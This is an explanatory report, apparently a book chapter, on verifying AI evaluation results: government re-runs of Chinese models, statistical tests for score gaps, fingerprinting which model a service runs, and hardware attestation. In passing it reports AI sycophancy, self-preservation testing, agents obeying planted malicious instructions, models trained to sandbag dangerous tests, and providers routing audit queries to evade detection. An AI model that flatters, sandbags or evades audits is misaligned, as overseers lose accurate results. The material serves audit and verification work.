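Re-running a test doesn't rely on the developer's records, and it is easiest when the developer has published the model's weights. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, with the settings Z.ai recommends. Because CAISI did not use Z.ai's interface, none of its private test questions passed through Z.ai's servers.

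CAISI then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, in science and mathematics, and reproduced the scores. It did this to check its own set-up as much as Z.ai's honesty. If CAISI's scores had been far below Z.ai's, the most likely explanation would have been a wrong setting, and CAISI's results on new tests would have been suspect too.

A Verifier who keeps adjusting the set-up during calibration until the score matches the developer's will eventually confirm almost any reported score. The Verifier can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which settings to try and when to stop.

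Running the weights locally tests the model rather than the product. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own interface might give different results, especially for safeguards, because a company can add filters that are not part of the weights.

Testing a closed model through its owner's interface shows the owner every question, so a secret test is most trustworthy the first time somebody uses it. The Verifier also has to assume that the interface serves the named model. Some re-runs need the owner's help. For example, CAISI tested the hacking and other capabilities of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do.

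### What CAISI found about Chinese models

CAISI's first large exercise of this kind, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

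Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi scored 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified against DeepSeek's 54.8%, and both scored 40.0% on Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

The April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro further illustrates how reported results go wrong. DeepSeek's own data put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI (2026) judged it closer to GPT-5, then about eight months old.

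They did not disagree about the one score that CAISI set out to reproduce. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek reported 90.1%, as SemiAnalysis records, and CAISI got 90.4% with a standard error of 2.1 points. The disagreement came from the choice of tests. CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
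|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32%, estimated from a subset | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Only to a few outsiders | 46% | 63% |

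The two models score about the same on the science and mathematics tests, and DeepSeek is sometimes ahead. DeepSeek trails by 16 and 17 points on the two tests with unpublished questions. One explanation is that its training data contained public test questions or very similar material. But it also trails by 14 points on the hacking test, whose questions are public, so it may be weaker at the kinds of task in these three tests. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

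CAISI uses item response theory, a method from human exams, to turn the scores into a lag in months. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and compares the models' abilities. V4 Pro scores 800 on CAISI's scale and Opus 4.6 scores 999, so Opus has about three times the odds of solving a given task.

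The answer depends on which tasks are included, and CAISI gave equal weight to each of five fields. It reports that it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, which is the right precaution against choosing them by their results, but readers have to trust that it did so.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability. In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, with standard errors of about 4 points each. Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had no claims to verify in those areas and supplied the only figures.

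Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI tested how well Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, could carry out cyberattacks. They published their results before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights, and ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. On ExploitBench, which has 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

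The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten.

### Can CAISI be neutral?

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and its 2025 report called Chinese models "adversary AI", as South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's chart, in which China falls further behind, with an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stays roughly constant.

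The two charts average different tests, so they could differ even if nobody was biased. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers, which it would probably have left out if it were inventing results to embarrass China. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the public hijacking attacks it tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded.

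A subtler bias could enter through CAISI's choice of tests, which is hard to check. PortBench contributes a lot to CAISI's verdicts on DeepSeek and Z.ai, but only CAISI has the questions. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) points out that the American models behind the 76.2% average in the Kimi K3 comparison are unnamed, so even someone with the same access would not know which models to run. CAISI becomes a Prover when it publishes such a figure, and this one does not meet the standards of a checkable report.

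### Re-runs by private bodies and rivals

Research groups outside government also repeat tests. Epoch AI re-tested o3 after its release and got 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. ARC Prize runs new models itself, using the same harness for all of them. These groups have less power than a government to demand special access, but also less reason to favour one country.

In August 2025 two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. According to the Ukrainian news site Mezha, which summarised a report by Engadget, Anthropic tested for flattery, self-preservation, support for dangerous actions and the ability to get around safety checks. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini similar to its own models but was concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Most of the models, though not o3, flattered users to some degree. OpenAI found that Claude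 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted. It also tested how often they made things up, and found that they often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

A rival has the skill to run such tests properly and a commercial reason to look for faults, but also to exaggerate them. Anthropic's praise for o3 is therefore more persuasive than its criticism of GPT-4o. Each company chose its own tests, so the exchange did not verify earlier scores. It also left out GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model. And it depended on goodwill that was already declining, since Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month over a suspected breach of its terms.

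### Why honest re-runs differ

Two careful evaluators can run the same model on the same questions and get different scores. One reason is sampling, which means that the model picks each token partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero turns sampling off, so the model always picks the most likely token. This removes most of the variation but often not all of it.

The rest comes from rounding. Processors round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, because the format doesn't have enough precision to store the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 gives 1.

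A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the chip splits these sums differently depending on its design and on how many requests it is handling at once. Servers group requests from different users into batches to save time, so the same prompt can go through slightly different arithmetic at different times. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different word, and a long chain of reasoning may end at a different answer.

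Rounding and random sampling tend to improve some answers and worsen others, so the total score changes little if the test is long. Differences in set-up tend to push the total in one direction. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told GLM-5.2 how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt. CAISI also notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, agent software and token limit.

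Evaluators may be running different versions of the same model. Developers often shrink a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run but can make it slightly worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8 bits per weight rather than 16 because that seems to be the version Z.ai serves to customers. It used the two repeated tests to check that the smaller version did not perform significantly worse.

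CAISI's own figures can change within weeks. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 gives the model a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4%. Neither publication explains the change. Outsiders might well have been suspicious if a company's score had moved by three points.

### How large a gap means something

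Suppose a company reports 80% and a Verifier gets 74% on the same number of questions. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the Verifier divides it by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and p is the score for both runs combined, in this case 77%. With 500 questions in each run, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 × 2/500), or 0.0266. Dividing 0.06 by this gives a z of about 2.3. If the two set-ups were equivalent, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur about one time in forty. Most statisticians take a gap seriously if its z is beyond 1.96, which would occur about one time in twenty.

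With 50 questions, the standard error rises to 0.084 and z falls to about 0.7. The gap is only three questions, and chance would produce one this large nearly half the time, so the re-run is inconclusive.

This calculation treats the runs as if each had drawn its own questions, but both used the same ones. If the Verifier has the company's item-level results, it can compare the runs question by question, which removes the chance variation from drawing easier or harder questions.

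Suppose both runs got the same 355 of the 500 questions right and the same 85 wrong. Of the other 60, the company's run alone got 45 right and the re-run alone got 15 right, so the totals are still 400 and 370. If the set-ups were equivalent, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test checks this by dividing the difference between 45 and 15 by the square root of their sum, which gives 30/√60, or about 3.9. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in ten thousand times.

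The same scores are now much stronger evidence because the company published which questions its model got right. This improvement depends on the two runs agreeing on most questions. If they had disagreed on 178 questions, about as many as expected from two unrelated runs with these scores, z would be back at 2.3.

Even this comparison leaves the 50-question test inconclusive. In the most suspicious case, the re-run would get three questions wrong that the original run got right, and none the other way round. If each of those three differences were due to chance, they would still all go in the same direction one time in four.

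A large z shows that something differed between the runs, but this could as easily be a prompt or a token limit as a false report. A Verifier who checks 20 benchmarks should also expect about one of them to pass 1.96 by chance. Matching scores can also mislead. With a standard error of 2.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, CAISI's re-run could easily have missed an inflation of 3 or 4 points in DeepSeek's score. And if a developer had trained a model to do badly on a dangerous subject, a re-run would reproduce the low score.

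### Where re-running stops

Outsiders can't re-run a test on a model they can't use. Companies often test a model before release, and by launch day the version they tested may exist only on their own servers. A model that a company uses only internally, or that a state keeps for its military, may never become available.

Keeping a test's questions secret protects against contamination, but it also prevents anyone else from repeating the test, even if the model is on sale. This applies to a company's private safety test and to a government's test such as PortBench. A Verifier can give the model a different test of the same skill, but a lower score may only mean that the second test was harder.

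Evaluators could in principle repeat long agent tests, but running them enough times to check a reported success rate is expensive. On the simulated company network, the two strongest models in earlier testing completed the attack in 6 and 7 out of 10 attempts. To tell a true success rate of 60% from one of 70% with reasonable confidence, an evaluator would need about 350 attempts with each model. A re-run of ten attempts could contradict a report only if the reported rate were very far from the true rate. The institutes allow up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 350 attempts could use 35 billion tokens. At DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro, $3.48 per million output tokens, that could cost about $120,000 per model, and many leading models are more expensive.

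Runs that the company never mentioned are the hardest to detect. If it ran a test twenty times and published the best result, a re-run will probably score lower, but on a single test the gap may be too small to distinguish from luck. A Verifier who repeats many tests can count how many re-runs score lower. If the company chose its scores fairly and the set-ups were equivalent, about half should. Fifteen or more out of twenty would score lower by chance only about one time in fifty. Selective reporting could cause that pattern, but so could a Verifier's harness being slightly simpler than the company's.

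## Is the model that was tested the model in use?

To re-run a test on a closed model, the Verifier's software sends prompts to the company's servers and specifies the model by name, such as "gpt-4o". The replies depend on the model's weights, the system prompt, any search tool, the filters against misuse, the sampling settings, and the software and chips that run the model. The company can change any of these without changing the name.

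In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering. It traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew the update within four days. Researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days before the update could not tell whether their findings still applied. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, by Ristea and Mavroudis, discusses this case and a more serious one. In December 2025, xAI's Grok was reported to be able to generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission and a group of US state attorneys general took action, but it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the fix.

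### When a name is enough

Programmers can avoid this problem with commit hashes in Git, a widely used system for tracking versions of code. A commit hash is a fingerprint of the code itself, so it always refers to the same code. Git also has tags, which are supposed to stay on one version, and branches, which are meant to move to newer ones. A model name like gpt-4o works like a branch, while a dated name like gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is more like a tag, because it keeps referring to the same model only if OpenAI doesn't reassign it.

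Ristea and Mavroudis define this formally. An identifier i, such as a model name, resolves to a configuration r(i; c), which is everything that could affect the system's behaviour in circumstances c (the time, the country, the type of account). The identifier is stable over a context C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A claim about the system is bound if the system's identifier is stable over the context in which people want to rely on the claim, and unbound otherwise.

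Suppose a regulator in Germany reads in June that Heron scored 22% in March. The regulator needs to know both that some system scored 22% and that a German customer who asks for Heron in June gets that system. If Heron's maker has updated the model since March, or gives European customers different filters, the customer gets a different system. The score may still be correct for the system that the company tested, but nobody can find that system to check. The name "Heron" could be stable enough for an afternoon of testing but too unstable for a certificate that lasts a year.

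### OpenAI's own fingerprints

OpenAI's older API attaches a short string called system_fingerprint to its responses. OpenAI says this string identifies the configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these strings between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They always sent the same prompt from the same account, with temperature zero and a fixed random seed, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

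| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even for gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the steadiest of the six, two requests picked at random from the two months would have the same fingerprint less than one time in five.

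The strings still carry some information about which version is in use. The undated gpt-4o shares 121 of them with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is 94% of those seen under that dated name, and none with the other two dated versions. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which states that requests for gpt-4o go to the August version.

OpenAI does not publish what makes the string change. A new value could mean new weights, but it could also mean a software patch or a different kind of chip, which need not affect the answers noticeably. So the 163 strings that Ristea and Mavroudis counted for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 do not show that OpenAI served 163 different models under that name. They did not test whether the model behaved differently under different strings. Their result does show that an outsider can't use the field to tell an important change from a trivial one. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated,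 and its newer Responses API leaves it out.

### Identifying a model from its answers

Without reliable information from the provider, an outsider can study the model's outputs, but asking the model what it is doesn't identify it reliably. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers often gave the right family or developer, but gave correct details such as size less than 5% of the time. A line in the system prompt usually made Google's Gemma answer that it was Meta's LLaMA.

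*LLMmap* (2024) instead uses questions chosen because different models answer them differently. The tester sends eight of these questions, a trained classifier converts the answers into a list of numbers, and the tester looks for the closest match in a database of known models. Ristea and Mavroudis report that this distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. The method is less accurate on modified models. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to trace 22 suspect models to the models they came from, the right parent ranked first in only 5 cases.

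Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check whether two services produce the same range of answers, without trying to name the model. The tester takes 25 prompts, such as unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia, and collects about ten continuations of each from a trusted copy and ten from the suspect. The tester then compares continuations of the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which they agree. The distance between the two services is:

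agreement within the trusted copy + agreement within the suspect − 2 × agreement between them

Suppose two continuations from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two from the suspect also agree at 12, and one from each agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both services ran the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the continuations between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the services differ.

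In simulations, this test typically caught a compressed or watermarked version of a model 77% of the time. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that makes generated text recognisable.) It caught almost every swap between different models, but only about three in four swaps between some closely related Llama models. Gao and colleagues used it to run audits of commercial services for less than a dollar each.

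Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, lower the cost by asking for very short answers. Models have habits when they choose between options. Asked for a random number, for instance, each tends to favour certain ones. The researchers ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. Each comparison gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two services were the same. They then average a transformed version of the five p-values:

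T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(½ − p)]

The transformation gives great weight to very small p-values. If one question has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, T is about 637, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.0005. One question can therefore be enough to tell the models apart, even if the other four don't distinguish them.

Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four claimed models whose costs they studied, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and collecting the stored answers cost at most 96 cents per model. The threshold still allows a false alarm in one out of twenty audits where the provider is serving the model it claims to, so a customer who ran the check every day could expect about 18 false alarms a year.

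A rank-based test needs only one answer to each prompt from the suspect. The tester has a trusted copy of the model answer the same prompt many times, then ranks all the answers by the probability the trusted copy assigns them. If the suspect runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over many prompts, its ranks should spread evenly, and bunching suggests a different model. Ristea and Mavroudis cite such a test by Zhu and colleagues, designed to withstand providers who try to evade detection. However, Miao and colleagues note that it requires running the reference model locally, so only the owner of a closed model can use the test on it.

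### Altered models on sale

Many companies sell access to open-weight models that others built. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 such services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

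A failed test doesn't prove fraud, because a host may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its software. But at the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that could affect the answers. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The researchers disclosed this connection in the paper and released their code and data, so others can check the result.

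Closed models are also sold unofficially. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't offer them, without disclosing how they get access. It found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers. The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers, and in 11 of the 24 cases LLMmap identified a different model from the one on sale. Higher prices did not seem to make a mismatch less likely, although 24 cases are too few to be sure.

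Zhang and colleagues tested how far such results can be trusted by setting up six services of their own, three honest and three with a substituted model. LLMmap missed 5% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases. Gao and colleagues' test missed 19% and wrongly flagged about 5%.

Some of the identifications are still doubtful. LLMmap matched the models that two resellers sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet these services scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. GLM-4-9B is unlikely to have done that well, since Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3.3% when the researchers ran it themselves. LLMmap returns the closest entry in its database, and here even that was a poor match, so the resellers may have been running a model that the database didn't contain.

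LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions there was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own API. An identity check alone would have missed this drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers were serving the real model but cutting its reasoning short to save money.

Resellers can also distort safety results. When tested with one method of tricking models into giving harmful answers, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who used a reseller would have reported that Google's model was safer than it is.

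### Providers who try to pass

A provider that expects an audit can send only some requests to a cheaper model. This works well against Gao and colleagues' test because the test measures a squared distance. If a share π of requests goes to the substitute, the average difference between the provider's outputs and the original model's is π times what it would be under full substitution, and the squared distance is π² times. If one request in five goes to the substitute, only 4% of the squared distance remains, while the random noise is about as large as before. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, when a compressed version answered 20% of the requests, the test raised the alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider.

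The provider can also recognise the audit. Ordinary customers seldom ask for a random number fifty times, so a reseller could send those requests to the real model and everything else to a cheap one.

Compression is difficult to detect even when the provider doesn't try to hide it. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit version, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy. On smaller models, Gao and colleagues' test detected compression less than 20% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 77% reported in the original paper. Cai and colleagues conclude that no method based on text alone is reliable against a determined provider.

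For many buyers, a compressed model is good enough. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its compressed 8-bit version scored 77.8%. An evaluator has more reason to worry about further training that changes what a model does on one dangerous subject. The evidence on detecting further training is a little more encouraging. Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model further on computer code, and their test, using only Wikipedia prompts, detected the change more than half the time.

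An evaluator also cares about some changes that a fraud detector should ignore. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78% of swaps to a different model and only 8% of small changes in temperature, but also 61% of changes between minimum and high reasoning effort. The reasoning-effort flags are false alarms for a customer looking for fraud, but they are useful to someone relying on a published score. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on reasoning effort.

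When the Prover is the developer, there may be nothing to compare the suspect model with, because the reference for a closed model is normally the developer's own service. These tests can therefore catch a reseller that cheats OpenAI's customers, but not OpenAI itself. An evaluator could solve this by saving reference answers during the test and later putting the same questions to the public model, which would cost about a dollar at Miao and colleagues' prices. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the questions so that others can repeat the check, and keeping the rest secret and changing them over time. If a company tunes its service to pass on the public questions, the secret ones may still reveal the change.

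A mismatch would show only that something had changed. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a new model from the same model with a hidden prompt or an added search tool. Launched products usually have prompts and tools that the tested version lacked.

### Committing to the weights

A commitment can show whether the weights in the product are the ones that were tested. During the test, the auditor records the hash of Heron's weights. At launch, or a year later, someone hashes the weights in the product. If the hashes match, the files are identical. The company can't tune a different model to pass this check, as it could with probe questions.

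The company can still hash one file and run another, so a hash that it reports itself is no better evidence than system_fingerprint. Something has to link the hash to the running software, such as an attestation signed by the hardware or an independent recomputation of some answers from the committed weights.

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose combining the two for customers of closed models. The provider publishes the hash of the base model in advance. While the model runs, the provider sends the customer hashes of its intermediate results. The customer can later choose any part of the calculation for a secure enclave at the provider's site to recompute and check against the hashes. The customer never sees the weights, and the provider doesn't know in advance which parts the customer will choose.

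A hash can also be too strict. Storing the weights with fewer bits gives a different hash, even if the scores barely change. A company that tested a 16-bit version of Heron and sold an 8-bit one would fail the check, perhaps without having misled anyone. It could instead commit to both files and let the auditor repeat the conversion, provided the conversion gives exactly the same file each time.

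A safety test also measures more than the weights. Google's new API-level refusals made Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse more of SecureBio's prompts, but a hash of the weights would not have shown the change. The commitment should therefore cover the weights, the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, the tools, the sampling settings and the serving software. The company hashes each item and then hashes the list of hashes, which gives one string for the whole system.

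Keeping the separate hashes is useful because different results depend on different items. Heron's 22% measures what its weights can do without filters, so it still holds if the company adds a new filter, but a refusal rate measured before the change may not.

Companies have to change their filters often because people keep finding ways around them, so a certificate that discouraged repairs would do harm. With a public log, the company could add a new list of hashes whenever it changed something, and a Verifier could see which items had changed since the test. If customers in different countries get different versions, each version needs its own entry.

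### Between the test and the launch

Outside evaluators often test a model before release, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol, while the company is still working on it. The company may then train it further, choose another checkpoint, or add filters because of what the evaluator found. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that auditors who can't tell whether a system has changed must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, even when it hasn't, or treat every use of the system as possibly uncertified.

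If Heron's regulator had commitments it could trust, it would do better to record the list of hashes on the day of the test and compare it with the list on launch day. If the lists match, the test results apply to the launched model. If only the system prompt or a filter differs, the regulator repeats the refusal tests. If the weights differ, it repeats the capability tests as well. This lets the company keep improving the model after the audit, as long as it leaves time to repeat the tests that its changes affect.

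For capability tests, however, the weights may differ for legitimate reasons. If the company trained Heron to refuse, the helpful-only version that evaluators test has different weights from the public one, so their hashes won't match. The regulator then needs evidence that both versions came from the same base model and that only a known amount of training separates them.

Jin and colleagues' method could supply some of this evidence, because it covers training as well as use. The provider records hashes at regular points during training, and an enclave can recompute selected stretches to check that the final model came from the committed base with the agreed data and settings. In their design the customer supplies the training data, but Heron's maker would have to open its own data to inspection. The regulator would still have to judge whether training the test version had removed some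 of the dangerous knowledge along with the refusals.

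## Can hardware prove that a test was run as claimed?

A secure enclave is meant to stop a company from hashing one version of Heron and running another. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the machine's owner can't read, so a regulator can check which program ran on a machine it doesn't control.

According to Trask and colleagues, a dishonest owner could otherwise read any data on the machine, or pretend to run a customer's program while running something else and sending back false results. Reading the data would expose the weights or the questions, and faking the run would make a reported score worthless.

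### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

Intel, AMD and other makers burn secret numbers into each chip during manufacture. The chip uses them to derive a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key. The maker vouches for each chip's public key in a published certificate, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The rest of the scheme depends on the numbers and private keys staying secret.

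When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave puts in main memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Anyone who copies the memory, including the cloud company that owns the machine, gets only scrambled data. But an observer can still see the program's pattern of memory use, as *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out.

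Recent enclaves can hold a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. It starts up in layers: firmware, then the core of the operating system, then the supporting software, and finally the test program. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip folds the new hash into a running record called a measurement:

new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next layer)

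Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing a single character of the operating system changes the final measurement, and no later layer can restore the original measurement.

The chip then signs an attestation report that contains the measurement. To get a fresh report, the Verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, which the chip includes in the signed report. Without a nonce, a company could run the claimed program once and reuse its report after switching to a different program. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated at start-up. If the Verifier encrypts its questions with that key, only the enclave it has just checked can read them.

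Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works on NVIDIA's H100 and H200. The GPU receives a nonce and returns a signed report on its state. The verification software checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked, then compares each measurement with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The GPU and the main processor encrypt everything they send each other.

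### From a measurement to known code

A measurement is a hash, so it can show that a machine is running one particular program but not what that program does. To find out, the Verifier needs the source code and a way to confirm that the running program came from it. Confirming this is hard because two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, and therefore different hashes. A reproducible build fixes the version of every tool and library so that everyone who compiles the source gets the same file, bit for bit.

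With reproducible builds, a regulator can read the source code of Heron's test software, compile it, and calculate the measurement that the chip should report. It can also have someone it trusts compile the code. Trask and colleagues note that just one honest person can expose a swapped program by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

Somebody still has to read the source code, because an enclave will protect a flawed program too. If the software allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed its report. Schambach and colleagues describe a common version of this problem in Kubernetes, which cloud companies use to manage programs. An administrator can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and read the data there. Enclave software therefore has to disable remote logins and restrict outgoing messages.

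Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the chip's internal firmware, because the source code is secret. But the report lists their versions, so a Verifier can refuse to use a chip whose firmware has a known fault.

### Testing Heron in an enclave

Suppose the regulator wants to check Heron's 22% with 300 questions of its own. It agrees with the company on the harness, the grader and the number of attempts, and both sides compile the software. The company commits to the hash of Heron's weights. One side starts an enclave, and both sides send it a nonce and check its attestation report. Neither side has sent anything secret yet, so either can withdraw.

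The company then encrypts the weights and sends them to the program, which hashes the file it receives and stops if the hash differs from the commitment. The test can therefore run only on the committed file, which secures most of the identity link. But the regulator still has to trust the company's claim that this file is Heron.

Next, the regulator sends its encrypted questions. The program runs the test and marks the answers, and the chip signs a report containing the nonce, the score, and hashes of the weights, questions and settings. The company therefore can't report a score without running the test, and if the harness cuts answers off after two hundred words, the regulator can find that limit in the source or the settings.

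Whether hardware can show that a company reported every run depends on who holds the questions. An enclave can't detect runs in other enclaves, so a company that had the questions could test Heron in twenty enclaves and publish only the lowest score, with a genuine signature. A regulator that has to send the questions for each run can count the runs. If the company holds the questions, the enclave could register each run in a public log. It would have to wait for the log's confirmation before starting, because the machine's owner controls the network connection and could otherwise hold back the entry until it had seen the score.

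Continuity also requires an enclave in the product. When the company launches Heron, the enclave that serves customers can check the weights against the hash of the tested weights and abort startup if they don't match.

An enclave does little to ensure that a score reflects the model's full ability. If the company trained Heron to do badly on virology, the chip will still sign the resulting 22%. Keeping the questions secret does prevent the company from preparing Heron for those particular questions.

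### What the signature leaves out

An attestation covers only what runs inside the enclave. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent in an enclave along with a guardrail, a filter that checks messages for unsafe content. They then altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation report in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. The verification step caught every change.

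However, the agent used GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's API, so the model was outside the enclave. An evaluator that set up a test this way could prove which questions it sent and which answers it received, but not which model wrote the answers. The researchers also warn against treating proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. The content filter they used caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and the proof that it ran was just as valid when it missed one.

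Developers can also forget to measure something. Gloria Z considers this perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail. She cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave design by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that unmeasured settings caused vulnerabilities. If Heron's harness reads its word limit from a file that nobody hashes, the company can change the limit without changing the measurement.

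*Attestable Audits* describes an enclave signature that ties the score to the model and the test. But the line of pseudocode that creates the signature includes only the hashes of the model and the test, not the score. This is probably a mistake in the listing, but a system built exactly as printed would let a company attach any score to a genuine report.

### A prototype and its price

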